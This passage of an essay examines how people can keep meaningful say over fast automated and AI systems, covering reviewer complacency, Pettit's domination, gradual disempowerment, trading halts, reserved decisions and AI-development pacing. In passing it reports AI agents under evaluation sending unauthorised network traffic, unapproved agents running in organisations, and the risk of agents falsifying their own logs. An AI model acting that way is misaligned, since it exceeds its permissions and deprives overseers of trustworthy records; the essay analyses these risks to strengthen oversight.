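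An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands. People caught only six that it missed, so adding human review would have raised the total to 943. Anthropic was arguing for its own product. The testers also had none of their own work at risk, so developers may be more careful in real projects. But low stakes alone would not explain why people did worse as the session went on.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. This rate alone proves little, because most commands are harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, which suggests that they still exercise judgement when the decision is substantial.

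People also feel less responsible when they have no real choice. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with up to seven seconds to choose an action in each. A simulated AI ruled out unsafe actions, leaving some participants with six options and others with four, two or one. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. Participants with one option had made the most accurate decisions in the earlier emergencies but felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six.

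The participants with one option did not compensate by holding the developer more responsible. They could have rejected the remaining action, but did so in only about 3% of decisions. If real supervisors react similarly, those whose employers leave them nothing to do but approve will sign for decisions they don't feel they made. The public may still blame them after an accident.

Review can become faster without becoming worse. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people checking whether a case meets the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can give when the person being sued does not respond. With the assistant, reviewers were 6% more accurate and took over 25% less time. If a check used to take twelve minutes and now takes nine, a court could let reviewers spend the three minutes saved on difficult cases. If it instead raised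 their quota by a third, they would be as rushed as before. Fast Company's *The cost of hollowing out human accountability* cites a time of 1.2 seconds for denying a health insurance claim, which is too short for any assistant to help much.

### Effective responsibility

Most people never supervise a fast system, but as citizens they share responsibility for the rules it applies. Besides her argument about recognition respect, Susienka makes a second one about the dignity of those who hand decisions over. It draws on the philosopher John Dewey, who wrote in 1937 that every mature person needs to take part in forming the values by which people live together, both for the general welfare and for their own development. Democracy starts to break down when people feel shut out and lose their sense of "effective responsibility".

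Susienka fears that if AI infers what people want from their data and then acts for them, they may stop seeing any way to shape their society and come to think that neither they nor their neighbours have anything to contribute. They would still have their inherent dignity, but they would be treating themselves with less respect than it demands and letting the abilities they need for moral judgement decline.

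Susienka also thinks applying a rule to a particular person helps people notice when the rule is bad. An official who has to enforce a cruel law may begin to ask whether anyone should obey it. She mentions juries that refuse to convict, and people who defied the US Fugitive Slave Act, which required the return of people who had escaped from slavery. An automated court could have enforced that Act quickly and consistently without any official having to face the people it sent back.

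Susienka does not think the power to override the system would be enough. She expects reviewers to conform, and thinks that even those who sign off will feel less responsible because the system stands between them and the people affected. Evidence from Anthropic's testers supports her prediction that reviewers will conform.

Dewey's phrase is useful only if "effective" means that people's decisions have effects, because it is easy to make people feel responsible without giving them any influence. A council could hold a consultation every month, thank everyone and ignore what they said. Its residents might feel responsible for their city, but they would have no more influence than a dispatcher whose Confirm button does nothing.

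It would also be absurd to ask citizens to take part in every decision. They lose no dignity by leaving water treatment to engineers or the switching of power lines to an automated system. They have a better claim to decide whether hospitals come before homes on the priority list, and to hear about cases such as the school hall, which may change their minds about the list. The news can take longer than a second to reach them, as long as they can change the list before the system does the same thing again.

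### Depending on goodwill

The political philosopher Philip Pettit offers a different reason to worry, which applies even if people never feel shut out. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines freedom as the absence of *domination*, which is being subject to a power that can interfere at will, whether or not it does. The classic example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never stop the slave from doing anything, but he could at any time, so the slave has to keep the master happy. Pettit suggests that free people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference.

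*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) compares a society that leaves its decisions to AI with a person under a conservatorship, in which a court appoints someone to run her affairs because it considers her unable to. A good conservator may manage her money better than she would, but she can't dismiss him if he changes. By Pettit's standard, that is already a loss of freedom.

The households in the dispatcher's city seem to be in a similar position. They cannot object to a disconnection until after it has happened, so they have to hope the system treats them well. But people can control a power even if they cannot stop it at the time. A landlord who knows his tenant can sue may think twice about an unlawful eviction, even if the court would not hear the case for months. People who can object only afterwards are not necessarily dominated, as long as an objection is likely enough, and its consequences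 serious enough, to make the powerful careful beforehand.

This deterrent fails when hardly anyone objects. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance* cites a study of Medicare Advantage, the private health plans that mostly cover older Americans, in which nearly 82% of appeals against denials succeeded. Yet patients appeal only a small fraction of insurers' denials, partly because they find the explanations hard to understand. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests, one patient in ten appeals, and 82 succeed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so assume the share of wrong decisions among the other 900 is only half as high. That still leaves 369 people wrongly denied treatment, who in practice depend on the insurer's goodwill despite their right to appeal.

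Pettit thinks only agents can dominate people. A flood can ruin someone's life without dominating her, and an ordinary control system is more like the flood because it has no will of its own. The power belongs to whoever can change the system. If a future system chose its own aims, it might itself dominate people, but the households would have much the same complaint either way.

Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist, reaches a related conclusion from Hegel's account of master and slave, in which the master comes to depend on the slave's work. If people choose goals but need AI to achieve them, he argues, they become "enslaved masters" and lose the freedom that dignity requires. Dependence alone is not enough to support this conclusion, because a surgeon depends on electricity and is not its slave. Green accepts that kind of dependence but thinks depending on another intelligence is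 entirely different. Pettit's account explains more clearly what could make it different. If only one company's system can run the grid, the company can change its terms at any time, and the city will have to accept them.

Someone could reply that a system does not dominate people if it is bound by rules they made. Pettit would agree in some cases. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he imagines a drinker who gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard and tells the friend to return it only at 24 hours' notice. When the drinker asks to have it back immediately, the friend refuses. The friend interferes with him but does not dominate him, because the refusal follows his own instruction and he can have the key tomorrow.

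The example suggests that people can control something that does not respond to them immediately, as long as they can change its instructions and know when the change will take effect. If the city's residents had voted for the October list, could find out how the system applied it, and could replace the list by spring, the system would not dominate them merely because it acts in a second.

In fact, the dispatcher wrote the list. Even if it is excellent, the households are subject to someone else's rule, and they are free in Pettit's sense only if they can get it changed. The dispatcher may not be free either. If the manufacturer can alter the software overnight without asking her, her list controls the system only as long as the manufacturer allows.

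### Why slow institutions lose power

Replacing the list by spring requires a council that can keep up with events. The sociologist Hartmut Rosa doubts that democratic institutions can. Unpredictable Patterns' *The Great Bifurcation of Time* summarises his argument that modern life speeds up in three ways: technology becomes faster, institutions and relationships change more often, and people pack more into each hour. The three reinforce one another, and faster technology often saves no time. If an email takes half as long to write as a letter, but people write four times as many, they spend twice as long on correspondence.

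Some things cannot speed up. Rosa's examples include the common cold. He also worries about democracy, which takes time because people have to hear one another, form groups and reach compromises. He calls the mismatch between faster and slower processes *desynchronisation*. When the economy changes faster than people can make laws for it, politicians spend their time reacting to changes they once hoped to direct.

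Unpredictable Patterns is more hopeful and suggests that AI could let people slow down. Algorithms already trade shares in microseconds while human investors take days to decide. An AI assistant could likewise follow events as they happen and tell a person about them when she is ready. The essay recognises that whoever controls the assistant gains power over what she hears and when. It also matters whether she can still act by then. An investor can usually ignore what happens in a microsecond because he can still sell his shares next week, but the households can't get back the hour they spent in the dark.

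The political theorist William Scheuerman applies the idea of acceleration to the separation of powers in *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004). In the traditional design, legislatures deliberate slowly and make general laws for the future, courts judge past events, and the executive deals quickly with the present. This works if the world changes slowly enough for laws to stay useful. When it changes faster, laws go out of date, legislators write vaguer ones and leave the details to officials, and executives claim emergency powers, so the legislature can lose power even if nobody seizes it.

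War is the clearest example. US law gives a president 48 hours to notify Congress after sending forces into hostilities. Fast Company reports that American forces used AI to help strike a thousand targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or one every 86 seconds.

Legislatures may have lost power to executives partly because they are slower, but legislators also hand it over so that others will take the blame for unpopular choices. They can act quickly when they agree, as Congress did when it authorised the use of force three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Still, if slowness has contributed to legislatures' loss of power, ministers could lose power to automated systems for the same reason. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) sketches how this might happen. Human deliberation seems wasteful next to a fast system, so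 institutions cut it. People then lose the skills they would need to challenge the system, which makes further cuts seem reasonable.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this worry to whole societies. They argue roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures now serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
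2. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because these systems need human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The damage spreads. A company that no longer needs workers can use its wealth to change laws and public opinion in its favour.
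6. If all these systems drift away from human interests together, people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence what happens, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

This can happen without any AI system rebelling, because firms and governments hand over decisions to avoid being overtaken by rivals that do. Kulveit and colleagues give speed as one of the reasons. They expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall behind, and think financial markets might eventually move too fast for people to take part at all.

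Kulveit and colleagues argue that people have influence simply because others need them. A government that depends on taxes has a reason to educate its citizens and keep them reasonably content, and one that depends on human soldiers and police has to worry that they will refuse orders. They compare a state that lives on the profits of AI with oil states, which can fund themselves without taxing their people and so have less reason to listen to them. The obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to give everyone an income, would leave citizens dependent on a government that no longer needed their taxes or labor.

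Norway is a partial counterexample. It has had large oil revenues for decades and is still among the world's most democratic countries. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, so strong institutions may survive a change in where the state's money comes from. But the Norwegian state still depends on its citizens to pay taxes and staff the army, courts and ministries, and AI could remove that dependence too.

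People might start to lose influence while they still appear to be in charge. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but the people in them have let the assistant's values replace their own, important work could drift away from what people care about even though it still carries a person's name.

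Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios in which people gradually lose power leave out conflict. The feedback in these scenarios always makes matters worse, as when automation enriches companies that then lobby for more automation. In real societies, people also interpret what is happening to them, organise against it and sometimes reverse it. They may act on the mere expectation of a change, as when a rumour starts a run on a healthy bank. Jedlička therefore expects the approach of advanced AI to cause sudden social upheavals and thinks a gradual loss of power is unlikely.

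The objection is a good one, though Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice the process and stop it. They answer that the means of resistance, such as the state or public opinion, would be under the same pressures, and that automated surveillance could stop protests before they began. This shows only that resistance might fail. Much depends on timing, because a strike works only while employers still need the strikers. If people organise in the next few years, they will have far more to bargain with than if they wait until their work no longer matters.

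### Whether people ever had much of a say

A sceptic might think people lose little when their decisions no longer count. For most of history hardly anyone could vote, and even now a single vote almost never decides an election. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) compared 1,779 policy questions with American opinion surveys. After controlling for the views of the wealthy and of organised interest groups, they found that the views of average citizens had almost no independent effect on policy. Other researchers dispute how much this means, because rich and average Americans agree on most issues. Still, the residents of the dark districts may never have had any influence over the grid, even when people operated every switch.

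People acting together can do more than the sceptic allows, even without a vote, though the sceptic is right about individuals. In 1917, soldiers in Petrograd refused to go on firing at crowds, and the tsar abdicated within days. He was unelected, but he had needed the soldiers to obey. An automated army would have no soldiers to refuse orders, so even people who have always lived under dictators have something to lose.

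Having a say also matters apart from how often anyone uses it. Swiss women could not vote in federal elections until 1971. A woman in Zurich with no interest in politics might never have voted after that either, and her one vote among millions would almost certainly never have decided anything. But under the old law her opinion did not count because she was a woman, and the reform ended that. In Scanlon's terms, the right to vote had great symbolic value for her and almost no instrumental value.

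But this works only if votes can still change something. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people stay numerous and prosperous and keep their formal authority but lose their actual influence. If the Swiss parliament could only approve what an automated system had already done, the right to elect it would be worth very little, even as a symbol. The paper calls such a loss permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence. A generation that leaves nearly everything to machines but could take back control has lost much less than one that couldn't, even if the two live the same way.

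The possibility of changing the rules has to belong to people collectively, since no individual could change a city's rules alone. Suppose most residents at the public meeting decide that schools used as shelters should keep their power. If the council can add that rule to the system before the next storm, even the residents who stayed at home still have a say in how the grid treats them. If the manufacturer says nobody can safely change the list any more, all the residents have lost that say, including those who never meant to use it.

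## Ways of giving human decisions time to take effect

If the council wants to protect schools used as shelters, it has until the next storm to change the list. Engineers and lawmakers can also make time for human decisions by making a system wait, making its actions easier to undo, or giving people something that can act quickly on their behalf. These arrangements have different drawbacks, and they restore different parts of what Scanlon thought people want from a choice: a better result, a chance to express something about themselves, and recognition as people entitled to choose.

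### Pauses fixed in advance

American stock exchanges stop all trading when prices fall far enough in a day. Regulators introduced these halts, called *circuit breakers*, after the crash of October 1987. Under the rules in Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), a 7% fall stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it for another 15, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. Exchanges measure the fall from the previous close of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, as IFLR's *PRIMER* explains. Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day, and neither can happen in the last 35 minutes of trading.

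Single shares have a quicker version of the circuit breaker. According to the US government's *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, trading in a share stops for five minutes if its price reaches the edge of a band around its average over the previous five minutes and stays there for 15 seconds. FINRA's *Guardrails for Market Volatility* adds that the exchange can extend the pause by another five minutes if buy and sell orders are badly out of balance.

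Regulators decided in advance when trading must stop, so nobody has to make that decision during a crash. This standing instruction gives people time to make new decisions. Stacey Cunningham, then president of the New York Stock Exchange, wrote that the halt gives investors "time to absorb information". *Critical Market Crashes* notes that brokers can also contact their clients and ask for new instructions. The halt lasts fifteen minutes, thirty times as long as the dispatcher takes to respond to an alert. Nobody loses a trade by taking time to think, because everyone has to stop at once.

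Whether halts calm the market is less clear. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modelled a market in which investors know a halt may be coming. As prices approach the threshold, trading surges and prices swing more, which makes a halt more likely. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. Chen and colleagues found support for it in market data and concluded that halts can leave investors better or worse off overall. If they are right, a halt gives people fifteen minutes to think, but the prospect of one makes them rush to sell beforehand.

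In January 2016, China's exchanges had a rule that paused trading if the market fell 5% and closed it for the day if the fall reached 7%. In an extreme case on January 7, the market hit both thresholds within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule that evening. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of shares that hit their own upper price limits during a market collapse. By one measure, the tendency of prices to move toward those limits grew six-fold as the index came within 3% of the market-wide threshold.

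American halts seem to have gone better. There was only one before the pandemic, in 1997, and then four in March 2020, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observes that prices fell faster as they neared the threshold that month, as the magnet effect predicts, but that the market then steadied near it on three of the four days. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices were more volatile just after trading resumed, but that buyers came back for the shares that had fallen hardest.

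WFE, the exchanges' trade association, found that traders held back before the halts instead of rushing to trade. WFE has an interest in that finding, but *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also found less trading near the limit in most such events. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) found no magnet effect in 3,271 short interruptions on two European trading venues. These results may be compatible with the Chinese case, because a pause of a few minutes gives traders less reason to panic than the prospect of losing the whole market for a day. Four halts in one month are too few to show how much good they did. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests triggering a halt when prices swing too much, instead of at a fixed price, to weaken the magnet effect.

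A trading halt prevents investors who urgently need cash from selling, and someone who is at work may not hear about it until it is over. Halts are also possible only where stopping is safe, as it is for a market that pauses for fifteen minutes but not for a power grid in the second after a line fails.

A pause mainly restores the instrumental value of choice. It can also restore some demonstrative value, as when an investor uses the time to stand by a company that others are abandoning. It has some symbolic value as well, because the exchanges are making very fast machines wait for people.

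### Acting reversibly or after a delay

A system can also keep running but hold back a single action, or carry it out in a way that people can undo. Kozlowska (2021), in *Slow AI and The Culture of Speed*, recommends that systems making important decisions delay acting on them, so that a person can interpret the result, consult other experts, and then confirm or override it. One of her examples is Amazon's system for tracking warehouse workers, which a company lawyer wrote had generated warnings and dismissals for low productivity without input from supervisors. If a dismissal took effect only after a week, a worker would have time to explain that she had stopped working because her scanner was broken.

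Kozlowska's version needs someone to confirm each action, which brings back the queues that make employers want to stop asking. A delay can instead let the action go ahead unless somebody objects. Such a delay is worth having if

$$p \times c \times H > C$$

where $p$ is the chance that the action is wrong, $c$ is the chance that somebody catches the mistake in time, $H$ is the harm this prevents and $C$ is the cost of waiting. Suppose one in a thousand of a company's bulk deletions is a mistake that would cost $100,000, and somebody would notice half of these within a week. Keeping the files for that week saves $50 per deletion on average, so it is well worth paying $2 for storage. For the patient who needs adrenaline, waiting costs a large chance of death, and no realistic value of $p$ would justify it.

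The delay achieves nothing if nobody looks at the files during the week, because $c$ is then zero. Undoing an action can also come too late to reverse its effects. The council can pay the tenant the benefit it wrongly refused, but his landlord may have let the flat to someone else by then. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls AI inside institutions, argues that people control an irreversible decision only if they can prevent or limit it beforehand.

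A delay restores instrumental value for whoever can use it, and a considered objection can have demonstrative value. The delay's symbolic value depends on who gets the time. The tenant's standing is no better than before if only the council's staff can reverse a refusal during the week. But if the council first writes to ask him whether its figure for his wages is correct, it treats him as someone whose answer might matter.

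### Reserving decisions for people

People could keep making some decisions, however long they take to decide. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a short public list of such decisions for AI companies: starting a training run above a stated size, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, and letting AI agents act outside a closed test environment. Someone who does not report to the chief executive would have the power to stop any of them. They compare this to a rocket launch, where the controllers ask every station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket.

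A decision is a good candidate for reserving to people if waiting does little harm, a mistake would be hard to undo, and reasonable people could disagree about the answer. Deciding whether hospitals should keep their power before homes meets these conditions, but choosing which two districts to disconnect within a second does not. Susienka defends a right to a human decision, which would reserve some medical and legal decisions in the same way.

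Reserving a decision for a person does little good if that person has to rush. In 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. But Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen. Missile submarines help relieve this time pressure because they can survive a first attack. A president who knows he could retaliate later has less reason to launch immediately on evidence that may be false.

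Reserving decisions for people causes delay and sometimes makes the decisions worse, since people make mistakes that a system would not. Reservations can also be bypassed. Suppose the council reserves any benefit cut of more than £1,000 a year for an official. A system could still take £1,200 from someone through four separate cuts of £300, without any official deciding to. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a company could write its list so that the list never applies, and that a release comes after perhaps hundreds of earlier decisions that may have made it inevitable.

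When people have enough time and real alternatives, reserving a decision for them can restore all three values, though it may not always produce a better result. It does most for the two values other than better results. The husband who chooses his wife's present himself is reserving a decision, and a system that chose faster would give him nothing he cares about.

### Delegates that act for a person

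Another approach is to give people AI delegates that are as fast as the systems they face. Suppose every household and public building in the dispatcher's city had one. When the line fails, the control system queries all the delegates in the two districts about the effects of losing power. The school caretaker's delegate reports within a tenth of a second that the hall is full of people sheltering from the cold, and the system picks a different district. No person decides anything during that second, but the system receives information that the October list could not have contained.

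People already take part in many things through others. A defendant speaks through her lawyer, and voters make laws through their representatives. Hanna Pitkin argued in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) that a representative must act in people's interests and be responsive to them the whole time he represents them, in addition to being authorised at the start and held to account at the end.

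Suppose one voter appoints a proxy and tells him what she cares about. For another voter, an official uses personal data to predict how he would have voted and fills in his ballot. Both ballots may be exactly what the voters would have wanted, but only the first voter has taken part. An AI delegate that acts on a prediction nobody approved is like that official, even if the prediction is accurate.

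Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a power of attorney hands over control only in writing, to a named person, within limits, and in a form the giver can take back. They say that control handed to AI agents today has none of these features. An agent stores an instruction but not the purpose behind it, and may go on following it after the person has moved on. They cite a 2026 survey, paid for by a vendor of control tools, in which 82% of organisations found unapproved agents running. They want every agent to have a named owner, a one-line purpose, no more permissions than the purpose needs, and an expiry date. A separate system should record what the agent does, since an agent could falsify its own log.

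Even a loyal delegate causes problems. If every household's delegate claims that its household cannot do without power, the claims are no use for deciding who gets it, so somebody has to check them. People who can pay for better delegates will get better treatment. Once most people have a delegate, designers will also have less reason to make systems wait for people to respond themselves, which will leave those without a delegate worse off than before.

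A similar dispute has begun about whole societies. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger thezvi uses "handoverism" to mean planning to let AI systems take charge, and argues that most AI companies know people don't want this but have no better plan. An AI system that nobody could dismiss would be ruling people rather than acting as their delegate, even if it ruled well.

Delegates could therefore preserve much of the instrumental value of choice, but they preserve much less of its demonstrative value, since a present chosen by an assistant shows little about the husband. They have symbolic value if people can appoint them, find out what they did and dismiss them. Under those conditions, people who are represented still take part, though less fully than if they decided in person.

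### Speeding people up

The dispatcher would have to become thirty times faster to respond within one second, and neither brain implants nor muscle stimulation would speed her up nearly that much. Even at twice her speed, she would need fifteen seconds, while a software company can make its product several times faster in a single release.

Practice can produce much larger gains. A pilot who has rehearsed an engine failure hundreds of times may react in a second or two. She is applying a decision she made in training, not deliberating faster, so the drill is much like the October list, except that she carries it in her head and may notice when something doesn't fit.

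The economist Robin Hanson describes a more radical possibility in *The Age of Em* (2016), where computer copies of human brains typically run about a thousand times faster than the originals. A copy of the dispatcher could respond in 30 milliseconds. Nobody has made such a copy, and philosophers disagree about whether it would be her. If it would not, a delegate with her memories would be responding while she was still reading the alert.

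Enhancement could also damage the standing it is meant to protect. If a utility hired only dispatchers with implants, dispatchers who refused surgery would lose their careers. If citizens had to be fast to have a say, the woman of 85 who needs four minutes to answer a text would be further behind than she is now. Enhancement keeps the demonstrative value of acting for oneself, but its instrumental gains are small so far, and its symbolic value could be negative.

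OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, calls instead for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes the company's chief executive as saying that these limits could rise "as human capabilities grow". Human enhancement would then be one condition for letting AI advance further. The limits alone would not close the time gap, because a system no more intelligent than a person can still act in a second.

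### Control over the pace of AI development

All these arrangements take time to design, test and put into law, and AI systems keep changing in the meantime. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to greet another tree.

People who cannot keep up with each action could still take part by helping to decide how fast the systems change. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for this. Their letter, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, said that society may need "the option to buy time" and currently lacks the means, but it did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

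### Two published clocks

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI companies publish two numbers for every new generation of their most advanced systems. *Time to build* runs from the start of training until the system is ready for release. *Time to check* is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review it defined beforehand. The review covers what the system can now do, what people can no longer trust it with, and what remains unexplained.

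Rosenbacke and colleagues are more concerned about "review debt" than about checks that take longer than building the model, which are not necessarily a sign of danger. Review debt builds up when a company trains or releases a new generation before anyone has properly assessed the important questions about the last one. Suppose a company finishes a model every four months and one team needs six months to check each. The team finishes checking the sixth model sixteen months after it was built, just as the company completes its tenth. A second team would clear the backlog, but each result would still arrive two months after the next model.

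The companies would therefore also publish a rule listing the checks they must complete before the next important step. They can publish the clocks and the rule alone, without slowing down or revealing anything about their models' capabilities. A contract, and eventually a law, would make the rule binding.

A recent incident gives the proposal some support. In May 2026, engineers at OpenAI saw unauthorised network traffic from AI agents under evaluation, but they did not understand how serious it was until an audit in July. We can't infer from one case how long checks usually take, but it shows that even a company's own engineers can take two months to understand a problem they have noticed.

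Companies could manipulate the numbers by starting the building clock late or choosing an easy review, so under the proposal an independent supervisor would keep both clocks. Publishing the numbers also changes nothing if nobody can act on them. Karpf (2026) makes this point about outside monitoring in general in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that bank regulators have an effect only because they are backed by serious penalties. The clocks are still useful to the public, because a voter who can't evaluate a model can ask why a company released one in March when the check would not finish until May.

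### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic was slowing part of its work. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects stopping AI development but argues that companies must slow down enough to get through this stage safely. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the company postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. No particular incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if the company is not satisfied by January.

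As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. Amodei wants a law that would require much longer waits, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying that this delay should "make sure humans stay in the loop of AI development".

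The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated what these measures would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The gain is so small because the company's other research continues. The waiting periods do more if they last throughout the period of rapid progress:

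| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, but they suggest that a short wait repeated with every model matters more than one longer delay. A fixed wait can still end before the check does. If a review takes 60 days and the wait is 14, the company can use the model for 46 days before the review is finished. Rosenbacke and colleagues' completion rule would avoid this.

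A delay that a company imposes on itself may also give the public a little time, but it is doubtful that the public has any say in it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders cannot verify either measure, and that Anthropic alone decides when the training delay ends. A law would give people more of a say, including those who want to go further. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

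### Rivals and the victims of delay

The main objection to waiting is that rivals who don't wait will win. A company that pauses alone may lose its lead without making anyone safer, and so may a country. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* notes that scientists restrained themselves over new DNA techniques in 1975, but that commercial rivals rarely do. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that when Amodei first called for a slowdown, in September, President Trump replied "whoever wins AI wins", and China dismissed the call as a "Cold War playbook".

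One way to give people time to decide is to make everyone wait at once, as a trading halt does. OpenAI argues that shared standards would stop careful companies from falling behind. Agreement is harder between hostile countries, but in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites.

Another reply is that a leader can wait a little without losing its lead. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-week wait would use up between a ninth and a quarter of that lead. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the lead is larger than Amodei says. Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years, far longer than any lead, and therefore wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If negotiations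 failed, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. A leader can therefore delay briefly without an agreement, but probably not for long.

Delay also harms people. Amodei (2026) recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. Suppose AI will bring treatments that save 10 million lives a year. Postponing them by six weeks would lead to more than a million deaths, and postponing them by two or three days would lead to about 55,000 to 80,000. If Lifland's estimate is right and treatments arrive in step with AI capabilities, Anthropic's delay would lead to far fewer deaths than a six-week postponement of treatments. By the same estimate, it would also add very little safety.

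Pacing does not have to delay every benefit. Semafor's *View* argues that existing AI systems could drive years of innovation even if work on more advanced ones stopped today, so hospitals could keep improving their use of current models. Delay could lead to deaths, but so could going too fast. With 8 billion people alive, a year's delay that led to 10 million deaths would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of a disaster that killed everyone by more than one in 800. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, puts the chance of such a disaster within a decade above 10%. If he is right, a year of well-used delay could easily be worth it, but it would do more harm than good if it let a more reckless developer take the lead.

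These numbers are too uncertain for experts to settle the matter for everyone. A patient who may die waiting for a treatment has as strong a claim to be heard about the pace as someone who fears losing control of AI. If the decision stays with a few companies, neither has much say.

Set against Scanlon's three values, the arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Instrumental value | Demonstrative value | Symbolic value |
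|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic pauses | Good where stopping is safe | Some, for people who use the pause to decide | Some, because machines wait for people |
| Reversible or delayed action | Good if somebody looks in time | Some, in a considered objection | Only for those who get notice and can object |
| Reserved decisions | Mixed, since people can be slower or less accurate | High | High, if people have enough time |
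| AI delegates | Potentially high | Low | Some, if people can appoint, check and dismiss them |
| Speeding people up | Low so far | High, because people act for themselves | Possibly negative for slower people |
| Control over the pace of AI | Potentially high, if people use the time well | Some, in what a society chooses to wait for | High if the public helps set the pace, low if companies set it alone |
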